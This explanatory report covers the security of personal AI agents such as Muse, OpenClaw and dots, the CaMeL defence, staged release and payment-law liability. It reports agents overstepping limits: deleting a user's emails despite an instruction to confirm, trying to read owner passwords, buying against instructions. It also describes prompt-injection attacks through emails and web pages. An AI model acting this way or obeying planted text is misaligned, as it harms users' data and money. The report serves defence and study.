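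An outside researcher later found another flaw, which could have let an attacker into a user's own virtual machine (Reuters, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found*, 2026). These discoveries don't show that anyone lost data, but they do show that "isolated" describes what the engineers intend, and that achieving it depends on a large amount of software having no serious mistakes. The stakes are also higher than for a laptop, because one company's servers hold the mail and logins of everyone who uses the product. Koebler's source said many senior engineers at Meta thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is weak evidence about the odds because it is one anonymous person's account of colleagues' opinions, but the source is close to the system.

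Separate machines don't help much against a hostile email sent to thousands of users, because each copy arrives on a different machine and the attacker doesn't need to move between them.

At launch, Meta vice president David Singleton acknowledged to Wired that the company could technically look inside users' virtual machines, although its policies forbid it, SiliconANGLE reports. Some data also leaves the machine in normal use, because the language model runs elsewhere and has to receive the text it works on. By default, Meta may use people's queries to its models, according to Axios, though users can turn this off. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or the contents of the virtual machine with its advertising systems. The privacy of a mailbox connected to Muse therefore depends partly on Meta following its own policies, as well as on technical safeguards.

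### The promised Confidential VM

Meta announced a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, for "later this year". It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read the contents. Meta doesn't seem to have released it by early December 2026, so Muse users should assume that Meta still has the technical ability Singleton described.

The Confidential VM would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's hardware that keeps data unreadable even to the machine's owner. Meta has already built such a system for a WhatsApp feature that summarises encrypted messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta patched. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that such hardware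 is no "silver bullet", because any input the system fails to check can let an attacker in.

Even a perfect Confidential VM would not protect against prompt injection. The agent has to read the user's mail unencrypted to summarise it, so a hijacked agent can read it too. Encryption keeps Meta out of the machine, but Sentinel is still needed to stop the agent from sending data elsewhere. The model would need similar protection, since text sent from an encrypted machine to an ordinary server is readable there.

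### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

In Muse, the model that reads a stranger's email also decides what to do next, and the safeguards inspect the result. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which gives these two jobs to separate models. One makes the plan and never sees untrusted content, while the other reads that content and has no tools.

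Suppose a user types: "Send Priya the lease. Her new email address is in the message she sent this morning."

1. The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language: find this morning's message from Priya, extract an email address from it, find the lease, and send the lease to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the message. It labels the text with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
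3. The reading model picks out the address and returns it. The interpreter stores the address with a label recording that it came from the message.
4. Before the lease goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the recipient, the file and their labels. The policy either allows the call or denies it.

Suppose a fraudster has forged the message and added an instruction to forward the user's tax returns. The model that reads it may well be fooled, but it can't call tools or add steps to the program. The tax returns aren't sent because the program has no step that sends them.

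The fraudster would do better to give a false address. The program then runs as planned and sends the lease to the wrong person. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on CaMeL, stresses that separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them. The labels are meant to stop such a call. If the lease's label lists the user, the landlord and Priya's old address as permitted readers, the policy denies the call because the fraudster's address isn't on the list.

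It would also deny Priya's real new address. Both addresses come from a message sent in her name, and the labels don't distinguish them. CaMeL doesn't resolve this dilemma, which also arose with the refund email, but it can separate the doubtful cases from the others. If Priya were still using her old address, the software could send her the lease without approval. With the new one, it can refuse or ask the user, who might phone Priya.

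Ordinary permissions are much cruder than CaMeL's policy, which can allow one email and deny the next based on where the data in each came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an analysis of how companies might use the design, points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, a planted instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message.

However, someone has to write those policies and keep the labels correct. A company can hire people to do that, but few households will keep a list of who may read each file. If every file is marked "only me", the software will have to ask the user about every message.

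CaMeL also doesn't protect the user from false information. A hostile email can still make the reading model produce a misleading summary, and CaMeL allows it because showing the user a summary doesn't break any rule about where data may go.

### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a small reduction in exchange for stopping a whole class of attacks, though the guarantee depends on the quality of the policies.

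The design can't handle some requests at all. If a user says "Do whatever my landlord's email asks," the planning model can't write the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email. The design also can't handle much of the open-ended work that makes personal agents attractive, where what the agent finds at one step determines the next.

Browsing is especially difficult because an agent that works through a screen normally looks at each page before deciding where to click, and a page is untrusted content. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had the planner write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the agent might find. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, this retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. That isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure because the tests are different, but shopping on websites is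 more like the tasks in OSWorld.

Attackers can also exploit the plan's branches. If the plan includes "when the item is out of stock, choose the next one", a dishonest page can display a false out-of-stock notice and steer the agent to another product, even though the agent follows its plan correctly. Foerster and colleagues found that fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this and that further defences are needed.

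Other work focuses on checking the plan itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features of Python make it hard to prove in advance what a program will do with its data. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it. A rule might forbid the program from sending messages to outsiders after it has opened a bank statement. Finding a violation beforehand is better than stopping the program halfway, when the agent may already have booked the flight but not the hotel.

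### Separate accounts, browsers and agents

A person who uses an ordinary product can't install CaMeL, but can get part of the benefit by dividing up the access.

A separate email account for the agent is probably the most useful step. Read permission usually covers a whole mailbox, so the surest way to limit what the agent can read is to keep most of the user's mail out of its mailbox. The user can have shops send receipts there and forward any other messages the agent needs. A hostile email could still hijack the agent, but the agent would have access only to receipts and a few forwarded messages instead of 15 years of mail. Password resets for the user's bank would go to the main mailbox, where the agent can't read them. But the agent also can't search the main mailbox for details such as a sister's address, so the user has to type them in.

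Access to calendars and the web can be limited in the same way. Many calendar services let people share only whether they are free or busy, which is enough to suggest a time for lunch without revealing a hospital appointment. For web research, using a browser with no logins, as in the kettle search, leaves an attacker little to steal.

Separate agents for separate jobs help only if they don't pass free text to each other. Suppose one agent searches travel sites and another holds the user's calendar and passport details. If the first sends the second a note about the best flight, an instruction hidden on a travel site can end up in the note. If it can send only a flight number, a date and a price, in a fixed format that software checks, there is almost no room for an instruction, though the price could still be false. Shared memory removes the separation, because each agent reads what the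 others have stored. If the agents can communicate freely, together they can have all three of Meta's risky properties even when each has only two.

Short-lived permissions protect data less than they protect money. An expiry date can limit the total loss on a card, but an agent with an hour's access to a mailbox may be able to copy all of it. A short permission also doesn't keep out a hostile email, which can sit in the inbox until the agent next opens it. The main benefit is that access granted for one job ends before the next. If the user lets an agent into the mailbox on Monday to find an address and the permission ends that evening, a malicious product page the agent opens on Thursday can't exploit that access. Muse's narrower permissions are worth using for any access needed only once.

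### Agents on the user's own computer

Muse has isolation built in, but people who run an agent on their own computer usually have to turn it on. The security company Sophos notes that the sandboxes in Claude Code and OpenClaw are both optional. OpenClaw can run its tools in containers, separate from the rest of the machine, though its documentation calls this "not a perfect security boundary". Sophos also describes a tool called nono, which blocks access to sensitive files when the agent starts and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory. The operating system enforces these limits, so the model can't override them.

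A simpler protection is to install the agent under a new, empty user account on the computer. A copy of OpenClaw installed this way starts without access to the owner's private files, and the owner can copy in whatever a job requires. This would also have kept Jozefiak's agent away from the passwords it tried to read, because they belonged to the owner's account.

Cloud agents are starting to get access to people's own computers as well. In September, Meta announced that Muse would be able to operate apps on a user's Mac. Because the Mac is outside the virtual machine in Meta's cloud, the virtual machine does not limit what the agent can see on the Mac once the user gives it access.

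PYMNTS's *Apple Makes It Tougher for AI Agents to Access Macs* (2026) reports that Apple is changing macOS to make it clearer when an AI agent is seeking access to data. In its 2 October announcement, Apple discussed Full Disk Access, a setting that lets an app reach all the data on a Mac once the user consents. For years, people granted this access to backup programs and virus scanners, which did roughly the same thing every day. An agent may use this access differently each time, and may take instructions from a web page while it has it.

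A clearer request should help people who didn't realise how much access they were granting, but only if they read it, and the people who most want the agent to work are likely to agree anyway. Full Disk Access is rarely the right choice for an agent. For example, someone who wants help with a tax return can give it access to one folder.

### Which tasks can go ahead without approval

Each of these limits makes some tasks safe enough for the agent to do without approval and makes others impossible. The table assumes that the agent has no access beyond what the first column allows.

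| Limit | Safe enough without approval | No longer possible without more access or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mail, with no browser and no sending | Summarising new mail, listing bills that are due | Replying, tracking a parcel online |
| A logged-out browser and no private data | Comparing prices, finding flights | Checking past orders, or anything else behind a login |
| A separate mailbox that the agent can read but not send from | Sorting receipts and newsletters | Finding an address in old letters |
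| A calendar that shows only free and busy times | Suggesting times for a meeting | Moving an appointment, or judging which one matters more |
| Plain-text messages to the user's own address only | A daily digest | Writing to anyone else |
| CaMeL-style labels that someone keeps up to date | Sending a file to a person already allowed to read it | Sending it to a new address, following instructions in an email |

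The last row depends on the labels being correct. A mail provider, browser or calendar service can enforce the limits in the other rows regardless of what the model does.

Letting an agent answer every message that arrives in the inbox doesn't fit any row in the table. That task requires all three properties in the Rule of Two, so a person has to read the replies before the agent sends them.

An official form, such as a medical form, has to include private information and be sent to someone else, so an agent that can't see or send that information can't complete the task. The user can still limit what a mistake would expose by giving the agent a folder with only the documents the form needs. If the agent then attaches the wrong document, it will at least be one the user chose for that form.

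## Releasing early or building the guardrails first

Developers know how to build most of the limits described so far, but personal agents reached the public before many were in place. OpenClaw's creator released it with few controls and fixed it while people were using it. Meta delayed Muse for months to make it safer, and OpenAI first offered dots and ChatGPT Wallet to small groups.

### OpenClaw: released first, secured later

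Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a hobby project called Clawdbot. In late January 2026, more than 20,000 people bookmarked it in one day on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that several US shops ran short of Mac minis because so many people wanted one to run OpenClaw.

That month a researcher scanned the internet and found nearly a thousand copies of OpenClaw that anyone could reach without a password. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, gained access to months of chats and the keys to other services, and could send messages as the owner and run commands with full administrator rights. According to Kaspersky, the main cause was a default setting that treated any connection from the computer running OpenClaw as trusted. Some owners had put the program behind a reverse proxy, which receives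 requests from the internet and passes them on. If the proxy was set up wrongly, a stranger's request seemed to come from that same computer.

An audit of OpenClaw in late January found 512 security flaws, eight of them critical. By late April, the public database that IMDA cites listed more than 400. These counts are high partly because OpenClaw's code is public and its fame drew researchers to it. Outsiders can't read Muse's code, so a shorter list of known flaws wouldn't prove that Muse is safer.

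OpenClaw quickly attracted criminals as well as fans. IMDA reports that the security firm Koi found 341 malicious add-ons on OpenClaw's marketplace on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some of the increase may come from more thorough scanning, but Kaspersky says nobody was moderating uploads at the time.

The fixes came quickly too. By 27 April, OpenClaw's developers had released over 100 updates, an average of more than one every two days, and Nvidia had produced a more secure version called NemoClaw. But updates protect only the owners who install them. In May, IMDA still described OpenClaw's settings as permissive by default, and warned that a copy connected to a shared Slack channel might follow instructions from anyone in the channel.

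### Muse: a long delay and a late rush

Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026. Sheasha, a Meta vice president, writes that they had never before let software run unattended with access to their inboxes and calendars, and that this "didn't always work out as planned". Vishal Shah, who runs AI products at Meta, told Reuters that the company delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. He said the extra work allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar we needed to". Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September.

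Koebler reports that Meta started a push to strengthen Muse's security on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. According to an internal post, the push lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so it probably continued after the launch. Koebler's anonymous source at Meta felt that security teams were under pressure to fix flaws without delaying the launch, and called the results "half-baked protections". That is one person's judgement, and Koebler notes that a late security push isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch. The posts that Paul saw are stronger evidence because they describe particular faults that staff were still reporting in launch week, such as the exposed iCloud photos.

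Outsiders soon found more flaws. Within three weeks, a researcher told Meta's bug bounty program, which pays people to report security flaws, about the flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Meta at first gave it its third-highest severity rating, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). In November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a chain of flaws that could have exposed a user's private chats through a single malicious web page.

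So Muse still had serious faults after five months of extra work. The work may have removed many others, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much worse an April release would have been.

### Dots and ChatGPT Wallet: small groups first

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse, for subscribers to its Pro and Business Premium plans. A day earlier it had held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized actions. The decision shows that a company can release an agent without giving it the most capable model available, though TechSpot thought the timing awkward.

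In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why only Pro subscribers could use dots at first. He said that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for US Pro subscribers on 13 November, it also said it was starting small to learn.

Both products began to reach Plus subscribers on 2 December, 64 days after dots launched and 19 days after the wallet did. OpenAI told Ortiz that more efficient models had made the expansion of dots possible, and her report mentions no safety results. Because 19 days is shorter than a monthly billing cycle, some of the wallet's first users may not yet have received a card statement showing what their agents had bought.

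OpenAI also changed the default for large organisations. In September, Enterprise customers could use dots only if an administrator switched them on. In December, it announced that dots are enabled by default on Enterprise plans, though Ortiz says this will take effect on 13 January.

### The case for releasing early

Real use exposes faults that tests miss, partly because it involves far more errands. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 errands. A test of 1,000 errands has about a 1% chance of finding it, while 10,000 customers running five errands a day would encounter it about once every two days. Real accounts also differ from test accounts. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent worked well for weeks in a small test inbox before it started deleting emails in her real one.

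Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was glad that hobbyists were the first to use OpenClaw. He said in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) that this would teach people a lot about such systems before companies tried them.

An early release also lets users benefit sooner. Ortiz had rarely found a useful job for an agent, but changed her mind when her dot started sending her observations she hadn't asked for. In the earlier grocery example, someone whose agent reorders groceries every week saves time worth $260 a year and loses about $11 to errors, so a five-month delay costs that person about $104. If a serious attack would cost them $5,000, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers their chance of suffering one by more than about two percentage points. These figures are invented, but a real decision depends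 on the same comparison. There seems to be no public estimate of how much Meta's extra work reduced the chance of a serious loss.

Delay may also send people to less guarded products. Paul reports that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, which was free and already popular while Meta was still working on security. For people able to install OpenClaw, Muse would probably have been safer in April, even with more flaws than it had in September. The argument is weaker for everyone else. Kaspersky described OpenClaw at the time as mostly a playground for very technical people, so most of Muse's potential customers would probably have used no agent. The argument became stronger in late September, once Muse and dots were competing for the same customers.

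### The case for waiting

Shea-Blymyer credits OpenClaw's developers with trying to keep users alert to the dangers, but he thinks most people are unlikely to fully understand such technical problems. He suggests that average users stay away from OpenClaw unless they want to be the subject of security research. Expertise isn't always enough to avoid these problems, either. Yue works on AI safety, but her agent ignored an instruction to confirm before acting. In a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), she wrote that "nothing humbles you" like the experience.

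Releasing an agent early also means learning partly from the harm it does, and some of that harm falls on the user's friends, colleagues and customers, who never installed it. A trial among staff can catch some problems before release. TechSpot reports that Meta tried using human contractors to handle calls for Muse and reversed the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns.

Loose default settings are hard to tighten later because people build routines around an agent that never asks for approval. Adding a check breaks some of those routines, and the developer gets complaints. OpenClaw stayed permissive partly for this reason, but its developers also say they left out approval prompts intentionally. Steinberger can't recall copies that people have already installed, whereas Meta and OpenAI can change or stop the agents on their own servers.

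The case for early release is strongest when mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. If an agent orders the wrong groceries, the customer can see the mistake, report it and get a refund. But the victim of a data leak may never find out, and nobody can take the information back. It would therefore make sense to finish the limits on private data before launch, and to let people try small purchases earlier under a tight spending cap.

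### Whether the companies rushed

Hed Kovetz, the cybersecurity expert who won't trust these agents with his email or bank details, told CBS News in October 2026 that the leading companies had rushed them to market without enough security. He still sees great commercial value in the agents.

Meta's executives had already defended the release of Muse in September. Shah told Reuters that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake, but that Meta had designed every part of Muse to be as safe, secure and private as possible. Sheasha writes that most of the project's effort went into safety engineering. When Koebler asked about the late fixes, a Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work on safety. In its launch-day account of the safeguards in dots, OpenAI emphasises the separate check before dots act and users' control over what their dots can do.

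Kovetz wants to know whether the companies did enough to prevent mistakes, and conceding that mistakes will happen doesn't answer that. Meta might answer it by explaining its "minimum bar", but Shah's quoted remarks don't include a failure rate or a test that Muse had to pass. IMDA recommends setting pass and fail criteria before deployment, which makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever it achieved was good enough.

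Kovetz's criticism fits the last weeks before Muse's launch better than the whole project, since a company that only wanted to be first would not have waited from April to September. There is less evidence about dots. OpenAI started with a smaller group and held back a riskier model, but expanded access for reasons mostly unrelated to safety.

### Why companies launch before they are ready

The first agent someone uses has a lasting advantage, because switching to a competitor would mean connecting accounts, setting permissions and building up its memory again. OpenAI is letting companies try dots at no extra cost until 13 January, and Ortiz suggests OpenAI hopes they will become "hooked". Meta also has financial reasons to hurry. Paul reports that it expects to spend more than $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026 and wants income from sources other than advertising.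 Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

Security is much harder to sell than convenience. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether an agent books restaurants well, but can't see whether its virtual machine would withstand an attack. Agents with very different protection look alike until one fails, so a company that spends five months on isolation can't easily charge more for it. Publishing the design, as Meta did, helps experts compare products but probably doesn't help most buyers much.

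Companies may also have the wrong expertise. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, published on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that AI companies optimise for the performance of their models, while protecting personal data takes different engineering skills. He proposes keeping people's data in a separate store under their own control, so that security can improve independently of AI. Schneier has an interest in the proposal because he works for Inrupt, which develops this kind of technology. A separate store would not remove the danger from an agent that has permission to read it.

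Some commercial pressures favour caution. Businesses can refuse to deal with agents, and Constantin reports that Schwab, JPMorgan, Amazon and United Airlines are blocking them. An agent that few businesses accept is worth less, which helps explain why OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention firms. OpenAI also takes no cut of purchases for now, so it gains nothing directly when an agent completes a doubtful order. But the businesses that block agents are mainly protecting themselves. According to TechSpot, Amazon complained that Muse failed to identify itself properly, and fixing that would not make a user's mailbox more private.

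### What guardrails cost

IMDA describes a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and the earlier experiments show that its size varies greatly. CaMeL stopped agents from completing about one in 12 of the simulated tasks they could do undefended, while a similar design reduced performance far more on ordinary computer work. Telling OpenClaw to wait for approval before changing its memory blocked most of the useful changes along with the planted ones, but filtering private details out of messages barely reduced helpfulness.

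Guardrails also take up the user's time, since clearer approval requests take longer to read. But an automatic reviewer like the one in Codex can remove most of the interruptions.

Some guardrails cost nothing, because they remove access the task doesn't need. An agent that summarises email works just as well without permission to send it. Companies can't cite cost as a reason to leave out these limits, although a user who later wants the agent to reply will have to grant another permission.

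None of these experiments measured how many customers a company would lose to a faster rival, which is the loss that matters most to a company. If customers rarely leave over an extra approval, companies have much less reason to launch with fewer checks. OpenAI and Meta could measure this by giving similar groups of users different numbers of checks and comparing how many keep using the agent.

### Widening access in stages

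A company can release an agent before it is finished by starting with a small group of users, limiting what the agent can do, and relaxing those limits as evidence accumulates.

The evidence needed depends on how many people will use the agent next. If *n* independent errands pass without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious failures is below about 3/*n*. If a thousand users each ran one errand a day for a month, and none of the 30,000 errands failed seriously, the rate would probably be below one in 10,000. A million users running one errand a day could still have 100 serious failures a day at that rate. Limiting them to one a day requires a rate below one in a million, which takes three million errands without a serious failure to establish. A group of 100,000 users could complete that many in another month, so each stage of the release can provide the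 evidence for the next, larger one.

If users rarely complain, the agent probably isn't buying the wrong groceries, but it could still be leaking private information. To check for leaks, the company would need to inspect a sample of the agent's records, with the users' consent, and look for messages or web requests that the errands didn't require.

A company also learns little about attacks from a small trial. Criminals have less reason to study an agent with 1,000 users than one with a million, so the attack rate may rise when the company expands access. Bug bounties help by paying people to attack the agent before criminals do. Meta ran a private bounty before Muse's launch and opened it to everyone on launch day. The bounty offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, and Koebler reports a top payment of $300,000 for an escape from a virtual machine into Meta's own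 systems.

These bounties have to compete with what an attacker could steal. An attacker who could take $5,000 from each victim would make more than $130,000 from 27 victims. If each agent had only a $60 card, the attacker would need more than 2,100 victims to make as much. Spending caps therefore make a bounty more attractive to someone deciding whether to report an attack or use it. Bounties are much less useful for finding ordinary mistakes, such as an agent booking the wrong week.

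Starting with read-only access avoids most irreversible mistakes, provided the agent can't send data out through the web addresses it opens. OpenAI already limits dots to read-only tools when they do research that nobody requested. A company could also have a new agent record the purchases it would have made and the messages it would have sent, then ask users which ones they would have wanted. That would reveal many errors before the agent could buy or send anything.

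IMDA recommends a form of graduated autonomy, in which agents do low-risk work on their own and a person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions. The table lists suggestions for what a company should be able to show before each expansion of its agents' autonomy.

| Expansion | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| From staff to a small outside group | The agent meets criteria set in advance, and the software blocks deliberate attempts at forbidden actions |
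| From reading to acting with approval | Users would have wanted nearly all of the recorded proposals, and inspected records show no unexplained disclosures |
| From approved purchases to unapproved ones under a cap | Tens of thousands of similar orders produced few returns, disputes or complaints |
| From a small group to the general public | Attackers who could revise their attempts found no new severe flaw over a fixed period, and the company has shown that it can stop every agent quickly |
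| From off by default to on by default | Most users can correctly say what the agent can read, send and spend |

Returns and disputes show better than approval rates whether an agent can safely make purchases without approval, because people approve many requests that they should refuse. The evidence should also come from the same kind of task, since thousands of successful grocery orders don't show that an agent can safely book flights.

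All of this evidence is less reliable for a new model. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than the model before it, and a more persistent agent may try to get around a limit that its predecessor stayed within. Before replacing the model in an agent that already buys things without approval, a company should repeat the tests in the first two rows and require approval for purchases again until the new model has its own track record.

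## Who bears the loss and what the rules require

Some purchases will go wrong however carefully a company widens access to its agent, and someone will have to pay for them. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to a wedding on 12 June, and the agent spends $900 on a non-refundable ticket for 19 June. For flights at least a week away, US airlines generally have to either let customers cancel a booking for free within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long. The user doesn't check the booking until the third day.

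The airline can probably keep the money. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which a computer program can form a contract for the person using it, even if nobody reviewed what the program did, and the airline supplied what the agent ordered. The user therefore has to turn to the bank, the card issuer or the company behind the agent. Their chances of getting the money back depend on how the purchase came about. The agent may have misread the date, or text hidden on a travel site may have made it buy a ticket for a stranger. The agent may also have shown the wrong date in an approval request that the user approved without reading.

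### Bank accounts and debit cards in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, limit what customers lose when someone takes money from their bank account without permission. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft owes at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and a customer who does not report the theft within 60 days of receiving a statement can lose everything taken after those 60 days. According to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a bank can charge these amounts only if it gave the customer certain information beforehand.

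The limits apply only to "unauthorized" transfers. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces the definition, which covers transfers that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority and that bring the customer no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer "furnished the access device", until the customer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, a code or any other means of access to the account. That includes a banking password and probably a payment token.

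SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* gives the example of a friend who takes your card to buy one ingredient and adds a few things for themself. Because you handed over the card, the exclusion applies and the bank owes you nothing. Under the regulation's official commentary, customers are fully liable when someone they allowed to use a card goes beyond that permission.

An agent that books the wrong week is in much the same position as the friend. Arguing that software isn't a "person" probably wouldn't help the user. If the agent is only a tool, the user started the transfer. If the "person" is the company that runs the agent, the user gave that company access. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is more cautious, but also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association represents retail banks, which benefit from that reading,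 but the wording of the regulation supports it.

The hijacked agent is a harder case. The commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the card through fraud or robbery, which would clearly cover a thief who copies the card number from the agent's files and uses it. An attacker could instead plant text on a travel site that tricks the agent into using the card. The attacker then never obtains the card, and the agent has the user's permission to pay. A court could decide that the attacker started the payment, or that the user's agent did. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, lawyers say that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

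If the user approved the ticket without reading the request, they authorised the payment, and Regulation E gives them no refund.

### Credit cards and chargebacks

A separate law, the Truth in Lending Act, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, with no exception for a card the customer handed over. But use of the card isn't unauthorised if whoever used it had "apparent" authority, meaning the merchant could reasonably believe the cardholder had allowed it. An agent that pays from the user's own airline account will usually look authorised to the merchant.

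Cardholders can also dispute a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. That doesn't help with the ticket, because the airline did provide the seat the agent booked.

The card networks go further than the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, they promise cardholders no liability for unauthorised transactions and offer extra chargeback rights, which let a card issuer take money back from a merchant. Merchants fund these protections through the fees they pay on card transactions. The promise covers only unauthorised transactions, so it would not normally cover a loss caused by an agent misreading a date. A credit card is still a better choice for an agent than a debit card, because the user can dispute a charge before paying the bill, while a debit payment has already left the account.

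The association worries that agents looking for lower prices will route payments through newer systems, such as stablecoins, that may protect customers less. ConductAtlas' *MetaMask Terms of Use* shows that one cryptocurrency wallet holds users responsible for what an agent does with their credentials, including unauthorised transactions, though consumers in the UK and EU keep their statutory rights.

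### Banks that put the loss on the customer

In October 2026, banks began to notice agents working inside customers' accounts. Many customers had given the agent their username and password, which breaks the banks' terms, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

The banks responded by changing those terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that Citi, PNC and Citizens had joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in making customers responsible for what outside agents do. Citi's customers are responsible even if criminals hack the agent, but they don't take on this extra liability when they use Citi's own agents. The distinction has some basis, because a bank can test and stop its own agent, but it also gives customers a reason to choose the bank's agent over a competitor's.

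JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make the customer responsible when an agent misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. But a later clause, which may matter more, preserves the bank's duties under applicable law. The commentary to Regulation E forbids any agreement that makes customers pay more for an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows, and banks can't raise that limit because a customer was careless. If a court decides that a hijacked payment was unauthorised, terms like Citi's shouldn't be able to shift the loss to the customer. When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, the terms mostly repeat what the law already implies.

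Customers may still give up their claims if they believe the terms. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting AI agent losses to customers.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss. The UK's Payment Services Regulations, which implemented the directive before Brexit, set the limit at £35. Customers can lose this protection if they were grossly negligent with their login details, and a bank might argue that giving a password to an agent was gross negligence.

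Both systems also require two kinds of proof for most online payments, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. The approval must be tied to the amount and the recipient, so an agent can rarely pay alone. But it does not cover the date of the flight, so a user who approved $900 for the airline is no better protected than an American if the agent books the wrong day. If the bank failed to ask for the required proof, the customer generally owes nothing for an unauthorised payment.

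EU and UK rules also cover licensed companies that start payments from a customer's bank account. The customer's bank refunds an unauthorised payment first, and can then recover the money from the licensed company if that company was at fault. An AI company that obtained such a licence could therefore have to pay for some of its agent's failures. A company whose agent logs in with a customer's password has no such arrangement with the bank.

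A UK scheme also refunds up to £85,000 to many people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, but it doesn't cover card payments. The scheme is designed for cases in which the criminal deceived a person, and it is unclear how it would apply to a transfer by a deceived agent. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers, calls liability an unresolved question and argues that the Mills Review, a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, will need to address it.

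Shoppers in the EU and the UK have much better protection than those in the US when an agent buys the wrong goods. They can generally return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. The US has no equivalent general right. European shoppers can easily return an unwanted set of pottery tools, whoever caused the mistake, but the rule doesn't cover plane tickets.

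The table gives the likely outcomes for the $900 ticket, plus the simpler case of a stolen card number.

| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | EU or UK card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the date | User pays | User probably pays | User pays if they approved the payment, otherwise disputed |
| Hostile text made the agent buy a stranger's ticket | Disputed | Disputed | Bank probably pays if the user never approved the payment |
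| The user approved without reading | User pays | User pays | User pays |
| A thief copied the card number and used it | Bank pays most or all | Card issuer pays most or all | Bank pays most or all |

A user who bears the loss could still try to recover it from the company behind the agent, especially if the approval request showed 12 June and the agent then booked 19 June. But AI companies' terms typically limit what they will pay, and a lawsuit over $900 is rarely worth the trouble.

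### A record of the payment may not settle the dispute

These rules depend on what the user authorised, which can be hard to establish. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the AI company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three can be accurate, yet nothing links the charge to the instruction.

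This can happen because a website checks whether the agent has a valid permission token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The token doesn't show what the user told the agent to do today. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same problem for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed.

Luitel proposes that the AI company turn each user request into a signed set of limits, which the user approves before the agent starts. The agent would include a random reference number for the task in every request it makes, and the shop would check the limits before taking payment. In the shirt example, the shop would refuse the order. The shared number could reduce privacy by helping companies link a person's activity, so Luitel wants it to expire quickly and be visible only to companies involved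 in the task.

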